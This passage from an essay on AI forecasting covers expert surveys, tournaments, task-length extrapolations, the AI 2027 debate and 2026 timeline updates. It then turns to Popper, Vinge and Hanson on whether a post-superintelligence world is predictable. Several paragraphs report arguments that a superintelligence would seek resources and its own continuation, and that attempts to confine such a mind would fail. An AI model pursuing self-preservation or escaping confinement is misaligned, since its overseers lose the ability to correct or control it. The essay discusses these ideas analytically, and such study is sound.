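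Armstrong and Sotala also checked the "Maes-Garreau law", which the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007. Kelly suspected that people predict wonderful technology for just before the end of their own lives, so that they will get to enjoy it. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern. Wishful thinking may still affect forecasts in other ways.

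### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of the selection problem because they also reach people who would never have published a date. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a poll in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has since asked researchers nearly identical questions several times. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 2,778 respondents, it was 2047. The date hardly moved for six years and then became 13 years earlier in a single year, just after the release of ChatGPT. If researchers always thought AI was the same distance away, the date would have moved a year later every year.

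The dates are hard to trust. The same 2023 survey gave 2116 as the date by which all occupations would be fully automatable, 69 years after its date for machines outperforming people at every task, and the two are hard to reconcile. The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of AI by a given year or the year for a given probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's few answers and when they combine the curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. The change between surveys is better evidence than any single date, because similar questions should distort the answers in similar ways each time.

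One survey forecast has already proved decades too late. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

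### A tournament and a panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022, asked more of its participants than most surveys, whose respondents usually answer quickly and never learn how accurate they were. Its 169 participants tried to persuade each other through debate. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-range questions about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

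| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Predicting faster progress in every new technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the green technology forecasts worse.

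Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, though it didn't beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. The olympiad question was of neither kind, so the algorithms' success doesn't show that extending trends would have forecast AI correctly.

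The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel called LEAP, described in *Introducing LEAP*, which will question experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The median expert expects AI to matter as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century", but the experts disagree widely about the details. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI about an 81% chance or better of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30% or less.

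Todd, a writer on AI and careers who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts with what happened. The first two rows below show Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
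| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every one of these forecasts was too low. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts did better. The heads of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026.

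Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody had the data to tell whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often guessed halfway between. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise, a mistake anyone can learn to avoid. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores grow more quickly than people expect.

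### Extrapolating task length

Most current forecasts extend trends in what AI can do, instead of comparing computers with brains. They usually start from a measure by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. That length has grown roughly exponentially. A forecaster picks a length at which AI could do some important job, such as all the coding at an AI company, and calculates when the trend will reach it.

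Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a simple extrapolation. If the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every 170 days, it will reach one month about four years later. Four years is 8.6 doublings, which multiply the length by about 385. A month of work is about 167 hours, so the extrapolation starts from tasks of around 26 minutes.

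Two of the choices in this calculation matter a lot. One is the required length. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, has asked whether a month is enough to automate coding or whether it would take 100 years. The other is whether the trend is exponential or faster. The argument for faster is that AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length, so the curve has to reach infinity at some point, and an exponential never does. One way to model this is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from the Redwood example:

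| Assumption | Month-long tasks | 100-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 170 days | 4.0 years | 8.8 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |

Changing the required task length shifts the forecast by almost five years if the trend is exponential, but by little more than one year if it is faster than exponential, because the later doublings take hardly any time. If the first doubling takes 170 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 170 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,700 days, so the curve reaches infinity after 4.7 years. The starting point doesn't affect that date. It would be the same if models in 2025 could only handle tasks a thousandth as long, provided the first doubling still took 170 days.

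The data don't yet show which curve is right. *METR Time Horizons*, a more recent essay, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and projects six-month tasks by early 2028 if that continues. This could be the start of a curve that is bending upward or a new, steeper exponential. Kokotajlo leaned toward the second explanation in December 2025, because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and nobody expects those to go to infinity. Companies had also recently put much more computation into training by trial and error, and couldn't keep increasing it so quickly.

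### The argument over AI 2027

A dispute in 2025 centred on this choice of curve. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which a company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence about a year later. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because the distribution had a long tail.

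The scenario's dates came mostly from Kokotajlo's own estimate rather than from a model. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They finished the timing forecasts late in the project, when moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning.

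Those forecasts still attracted a lot of attention, because the authors had published the calculations. With its middle settings, the model based on task length gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth was faster than exponential, and September 2028 if it was exponential. In June 2025, a critic writing as titotal objected that the authors had little justification for the faster curve, and that this curve made the starting data almost irrelevant. The critic also pointed out that a curve the authors had publicised didn't match their model. Lifland conceded in *tdko's shortform*, an online discussion, that the publicised curve was a simplified version and that it was reasonable to judge the team by it.

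A year later, how accurate the forecast looked depended on which of the two curves was used. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that task length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the publicised curve. Across all the numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate that later data raised to about 75%.

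The critics had found real problems, and the AI Futures Project found more when it rebuilt the model in December 2025. With its middle settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's faster curve. New estimates of the settings, including how quickly task length was growing, accounted for only about one of those years. Another two came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could code by itself. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. The rest came from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computation that experiments need.

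Even the new model's forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from the faster curve to an exponential delayed the forecast date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the more recent doubling time of about four months gave a date of 2030.

### The forecasts of 2026

In 2026 the forecast dates moved closer to the present again. The milestone in the table below is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

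| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the change in April came from data, since new models had continued the fast trend in task length. But Kokotajlo had also cut the required task length from three years to one after being impressed by one new model. By August the authors thought task length had huge weaknesses as a guide, partly because there might be no finite length that would be enough. They added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

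The simplest version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If it doubled every 3.5 months, as reports from Anthropic's employees implied, the date would be November 2027. The forecasters found it somewhat reassuring that task length, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, though, because all three had been rising together and something that slowed one would probably slow the others.

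In early November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. It used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, because single benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for that from the public version.

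Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). That was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

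| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

Forecasters expect short intervals between milestones. *AI 2027* put about a year between coding automation and superintelligence. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that interval was about one year and Lifland's was about two. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median for AI better than top experts as July 2027. If that comes from the same version of the model as the February date, the two milestones are five months apart.

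These intervals are less certain than the dates make them seem. In a modified version of the model, ronbodkin assumed that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a measured improvement has any real value. This skill is hard to train because there is no quick way to check the answer. That change alone moved the forecast arrival of AI better than top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the related objection that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and aren't evidence of whether AI researchers would soon produce AI that is better at everything else. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR didn't rule out this extra computing power as a cause. In one model,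 doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Reports of how much AI speeds up researchers are suspect. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even if the factor were seven, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models instead of an older one. The typical answer was 40% of their colleagues, which implies a factor of about 1.3. The older model was also useful, so 1.3 understates the full speedup, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

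Other people who follow AI closely are also less confident than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and thinks many people were only then reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

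### A bias or a short horizon?

Forecasters who reliably predict dates that are too late can do better by moving all their dates earlier. This correction won't help much if the forecasting horizon is short, because the errors will fall on both sides. The tournament, the 2024 survey and the panel all underestimated AI, which is consistent with bias, but unbiased forecasters could have made the same errors. The errors aren't independent, because the questions mostly depend on the overall pace of AI progress, and one unexpected change of pace makes nearly every forecast wrong in the same direction.

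Many forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Good and Moravec gave dates that were too early, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) erred in both directions. They expected a top score of 88% on a well-known coding benchmark by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

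Lifland's own forecasts show how hard it is to know whether to move a forecast earlier or later. In April 2025 his median for AI at least as good as top experts was 2031. It moved to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, mostly because of corrections to the models, then moved earlier again in 2026 because of faster progress. Each change had a sensible reason, but anyone who adjusted the forecast in late 2025 on the assumption that the date would keep slipping would have made it worse.

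Some of the error looks correctable. People can learn how benchmark scores rise, and Todd reports forecasting better after doing so. They can also start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason. But they can't foresee changes in the trend itself, such as when AI progress sped up in 2024 and, at least at Anthropic, again in late 2025. An error in the slope grows with lead time, so missing such a change makes a forecast several years out badly wrong.

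How well forecasters did also depends on the baseline. On the questions in Todd's table, they expected some progress, but less than occurred. Their forecasts were therefore more accurate than a forecast of no change, at lead times of up to about a year and a half. There is little sign that human judgement improves on assuming the trend will continue, even over a few years.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a major milestone are much less precise. If AI automates coding by the end of 2027, Lifland's median forecast from December 2025 will have been about four years too late, even though it was made only two years ahead. But Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would happen by the middle of 2027, so the full distribution would have given some warning. Kokotajlo and Erdil have seen much the same public evidence, yet their expectations differ by more than a decade, which a bias shared by all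 forecasters can't explain.

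## Arguments that the future beyond a breakthrough cannot be known

The forecasters in the last section made large errors, which shows that forecasting is hard. Some writers have gone further and argued that predicting what comes after certain breakthroughs is impossible, however good the forecaster or the data. The philosopher Karl Popper argued this about scientific discoveries in general, and Vinge argued it about minds smarter than ours.

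### Popper and the chain reaction

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws which let social scientists foretell its course, as many Marxists thought they could. The preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) gives a short refutation, which goes roughly like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
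3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history, though it shapes some parts more than others. Popper accepted that his argument does not rule out some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. This exception is of little help in forecasting transformative technology, which consists largely of knowledge that nobody has yet.

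These arguments depend mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate to-day what we shall know only to-morrow". Part of the reason is logical. People can only discover things that are true, so anyone with good grounds for predicting that physicists will discover a certain law already has good grounds for believing the law. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and in doing so invents it.

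Popper also argued that no calculating machine can predict its own future results. If it finishes tomorrow's calculation today, the result is no longer a future one, and if it doesn't finish until tomorrow, it hasn't predicted the result. He extended the argument to a society of scientists.

The history of atomic power is a good test of how much follows from this argument. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons, because the year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, almost 70 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 250,000 volts. But at that voltage only about one proton in a billion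 split a nucleus, so the experiment released less than a ten-millionth of the energy that went in.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed by it. Soon afterwards he thought of a way round the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, one neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium, and the energy used to produce the first neutron would no longer matter.

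Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 but didn't know which element could sustain one. In December 1938, after years of disappointing experiments, he told the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons turn uranium into much lighter elements, the first sign of nuclear fission. A team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction four years later.

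This supports Popper on one point. Nobody in Leicester could have predicted fission. Szilard had probably thought harder about chain reactions than anyone else, yet he had almost given up on them in the month when Hahn and Strassmann discovered the reaction he needed.

But the novelist H. G. Wells forecast atomic power without knowing how it would work. In *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist finds out how to release atomic energy in 1933, and the atomic bombs that follow, unlike real ones, go on exploding for weeks. Wells did have evidence, from the work of the chemist Frederick Soddy, that radioactive elements give off enormous amounts of energy as they decay. The open question was whether anyone could release it faster.

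Popper's premise therefore rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that someone will make it. A forecast that someone will learn to do something doesn't have to include the method. The researchers who estimated in 2024 when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, for example, didn't need to know the proof. Forecasters of human-level AI have evidence rather like Wells's, because the human brain shows that a physical object can think. Such evidence is little help in predicting dates, though. Wells's date of 1933 was a lucky guess, and the nuclear mining explosives on Kahn and Wiener's list show that a capability can be physically possible without being widely adopted.

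Rutherford wrongly inferred from the failure of every method he knew that all methods would fail. Popper's argument also counts against this inference, since "nobody will ever find a way" is a prediction about future knowledge. The same objection applies to anyone who says that AI will never manage some task, unless they can prove that the task is impossible.

The details of a discovery matter more to its consequences than to its arrival. Atomic bombs affected world politics as they did partly because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, so only a handful of governments have ever had the bombs. If any workshop could have made one, the past eighty years would have been very different. Wells couldn't have known how hard the bombs would be to make, even if he had been certain they were coming. So Popper's argument is stronger about the aftermath of a breakthrough, which is Vinge's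 subject, than about its arrival.

### The opaque wall

Vinge's 1993 essay credits science-fiction writers with noticing the problem first, because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. Vinge wrote that these writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place unimaginable things millions of years away, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* describes the same idea as a "prediction horizon", beyond which we can no longer say anything useful about the future.

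Yudkowsky (2007) called this view the Event Horizon and distinguished it from two other schools of thought about the Singularity. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
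| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far weirder than most science fiction | The future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, until progress meets physical limits |

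The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims tend to conflict. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out extending past trends in computing to make predictions about 2099. Someone who does this also assumes that progress won't speed up once machines do the research, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. And anyone who expects an intelligence explosion to continue until it meets physical limits is making a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds, which the strong Event Horizon claim also rules out.

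Bostrom had already made a similar distinction in a 1998 comment, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). He distinguished three ideas in the word "singularity". "Verticality" means that technological development becomes extremely fast, "Superintelligence" means that someone creates superhuman AI, and "Unpredictability" means that we can predict nothing beyond a certain point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom took the first two seriously but doubted that Unpredictability would follow even if both were true, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made it part of the definition.

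The strong version of the event horizon claim is a short argument:

1. After the breakthrough, minds smarter than ours will determine what happens.
2. To predict what a mind will do, you must be at least as smart as it is.
3. So we can predict nothing about what happens after the breakthrough.

Bostrom's comment was part of an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) introduces their comments and Vinge's replies, which led to two weeks of open discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. In this exchange, Vinge noted, the most frequent criticism was of the claim that superhuman minds would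 be unknowable. (Several people also doubted that change would be sudden, which is a separate question about takeoff.)

### Would smarter minds determine everything?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped develop quantum computing, questioned whether superhuman AI would take control of every area that people care about. Very intelligent beings may have no wish to rule, or no talent for it. Nielsen observed that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman AI settled in some niche that people don't use, much of human life would go on as before and would be as predictable as it is now.

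Vinge found this plausible and went further, suggesting that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, though the less capable among them might remain on Earth.

Nielsen's scenario shows that the premise could be false, but we can't tell whether it is without knowing what the new minds would want. People have left most bacteria alone, but not the animals whose land they wanted to farm. So the objection only helps a forecaster who can already say something about the goals of minds smarter than ours.

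### Must you match a mind to predict it?

Yudkowsky illustrates this premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did. This is roughly correct, because anyone who could reliably predict its moves could have beaten Kasparov by playing them.

Predicting who will win is much easier. Yudkowsky made this point himself in a later essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), about a game between Kasparov and a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. A spectator may have no idea what Kasparov will do next but can be confident that he will win. Chess ratings make this precise. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average, this fraction of the available points:

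expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

As the rating gap between two chess players widens, the stronger player's moves get harder for the weaker one to predict, but the result gets easier to predict. Leaving draws aside, a spectator who knew only the ratings, and perhaps not even how the pieces move, would have a Brier score of about 0.01 on games with an 800-point gap, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

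This method doesn't work when the players are evenly matched. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, so the result of the 1997 match was hard to predict. A contest between two equally powerful AI systems with opposed goals would be just as hard to predict. The method also requires knowing the player's goal. The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. A spectator who didn't know whether it was trying to win, draw or arrange its pawns in a pattern could predict very little.

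Bostrom thought we could know the first superintelligence's goals. People will create it, or become it by enhancing themselves, so they should be able to influence its values. It would be powerful enough to make the world fit those values, so anyone who knew them would know roughly where the world was heading. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. There might be fairly few values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an end state that satisfies it as fully as possible, and the world would probably settle into one of these.

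The track hypothesis depends on the makers of a superintelligence giving it the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might give it the wrong values by accident, but treated this as a serious mistake that need not happen. Avoiding that mistake now looks like the harder part of the problem, since nobody has a reliable way to give an AI system exactly the goals its developers intend. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that a superintelligence will usually have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both help with almost any final goal. This argument holds even if the makers fail to give it the values they intended.

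In 1998 he predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This fits this later argument well, because more matter and energy would be useful for nearly any purpose, including his example of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible.

Hanson had also made predictions about space colonisation, and received an objection that applies to Bostrom as well. On the same mailing list in July 1998, Hanson offered one of his papers as an example of mathematical predictions about life after the Singularity (*Re: The Singularity*). Clemmensen (1998) replied under the same title that the paper was well reasoned but started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motivations of a superintelligence.

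Clemmensen's objection is strong, but Hanson's approach partly avoids it by relying on natural selection among colonists. If many groups are racing outwards, the ones at the frontier will be those that spread fastest, whatever the others want. So the forecaster doesn't have to know the goals of any particular mind. But this works only if there are many competing colonists, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be. If one AI controls everything, there is no competition, and the forecast again depends on that AI's goals.

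### Goldfish, butterflies and people

Vinge had compared our understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of us. In the comment that More and Vita-More reprint, Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because we are a certain distance above them in intelligence. People can think abstractly and have whole sciences devoted to how minds work, so he argued that they can understand the general nature of many possible minds, including minds more capable than their own. They had learned a good deal about quantum computers, for instance, after only a few years of serious study. Groups can also often understand ideas that are too complex for one person. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

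He had put it more bluntly in July, writing in *Incomprehensible Minds* that if superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, that would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind" (Hanson, 1998). He was answering a message from Damien Sullivan, who made a related point about computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with enough paper. Sullivan objected that people who expect to build superintelligence on a computer rely on this thesis, then assume that the result will do something beyond it.

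"Enough time" could be very long. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleep, would need over 1,100 years to go through what it considered in a three-minute move. Deep Blue's designers understood very well how it worked, but that didn't let them predict its next move. Hanson and Sullivan make a good case that superhuman minds would be understandable in general, but we might still be unable to work out such minds' specific conclusions soon enough to make a forecast.

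How much this matters depends on what the weaker mind needs to predict. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, pointed out that insects do surprisingly well around people. A butterfly does not understand people, but its instinct to avoid large animals works reasonably well on them, and lice and cockroaches have long lived off them. These insects' crude models capture the few things about people that concern them. But insects have had a long time to adapt, and they often do disappear from places where people try hard to wipe them out. A crude model that evolved slowly could fail if the smarter party changed its behaviour quickly.

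Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a possible being whose conscious part is no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition is extraordinarily good. It would coordinate huge amounts of information outside its awareness, as people do on a smaller scale. We could imagine such a being fairly well, even if we could never match its hunches.

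Vinge also restated his claim more cautiously, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found it hard to object much to this, and was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Their dispute then moved to timing. Hanson thought most people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable to us over a billion years, but few would accept that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

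Yudkowsky's 2007 summary therefore attributes to Vinge a school whose strong claim goes further than Vinge was willing to defend in 1998. The strong claim is still worth testing because some of Vinge's readers believed it. Hanson complained that many of them regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity.

### From "hard to predict" to "unknowable"

Even if smarter minds will determine everything and we can't predict their decisions, we may still be able to predict something about the future. Nielsen asked what it means to call an event predictable. An event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to give different probabilities to different outcomes. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election, but the evidence beforehand justified giving Clinton a very high probability. The world after superhuman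 AI would be completely unpredictable only if every possible future deserved the same probability.

It is doubtful whether anyone can consistently claim to know nothing about the future beyond a breakthrough. Suppose a forecaster who claims this treats every possible future as equally likely. If the two possibilities are that humanity survives or that it doesn't, survival has a probability of 50%. If the forecaster then splits survival by whether humans stay in charge, there are three possibilities, and survival has a probability of 67%. The answer depends on how the possibilities are described, so the forecaster has to make some judgement about the world just to choose a description.

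The laws of physics give more definite grounds for unequal probabilities. Nielsen's first example was signalling faster than light. Under special relativity, anyone who could do this could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no AI will manage it. Another example is that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, which two groups derived in 1982 from quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Existing theories may imply many more such limits that nobody has worked out yet.

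Nielsen also drew on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different calculations need. He wrote that researchers had resolved virtually none of its important questions, and gave the example of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer is no, then for thousands of practical problems, in scheduling and design for example, no AI can find exact solutions quickly in every case. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, so nobody knows whether this limit exists.

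Other limits are already certain. Succinct Circuit Value is the problem of finding a logic circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A short description can specify an enormous circuit, and mathematicians have proved that any ordinary algorithm that solves the problem in general must take exponentially long. Most experts would expect the same to be true of quantum computers, but Nielsen's claim that the proof covers them was too strong. In 1998 nobody had proved it even for ordinary computers that can use random numbers.

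These limits refute the claim that we can know nothing, but they count for less in measuring a foresight horizon, because someone who assumed that nothing would ever change would also predict that no one will signal faster than light in 2100. Nielsen's physical limits are more useful against the mistake he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the view that future technology will make everything possible that physics allows, so there is no point in predicting anything. Even if technology will make all of that possible, we still have to find out what physics allows. To beat the "no change" baseline, a forecast has to name something that will be different, as Bostrom's prediction about colonising space does, and forecasts like that need assumptions about goals.

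Vinge made several such forecasts himself in the essay that describes the wall. He predicted that attempts to confine a superhuman mind would fail, and that the new era would still have plenty of uses for machines of roughly human intelligence. He also thought a central feature of the most advanced minds would probably be the ability to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. These forecasts may be wrong, but he could not have made them if he had believed the aftermath was completely unknowable.

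### If nobody can know, why try to steer?

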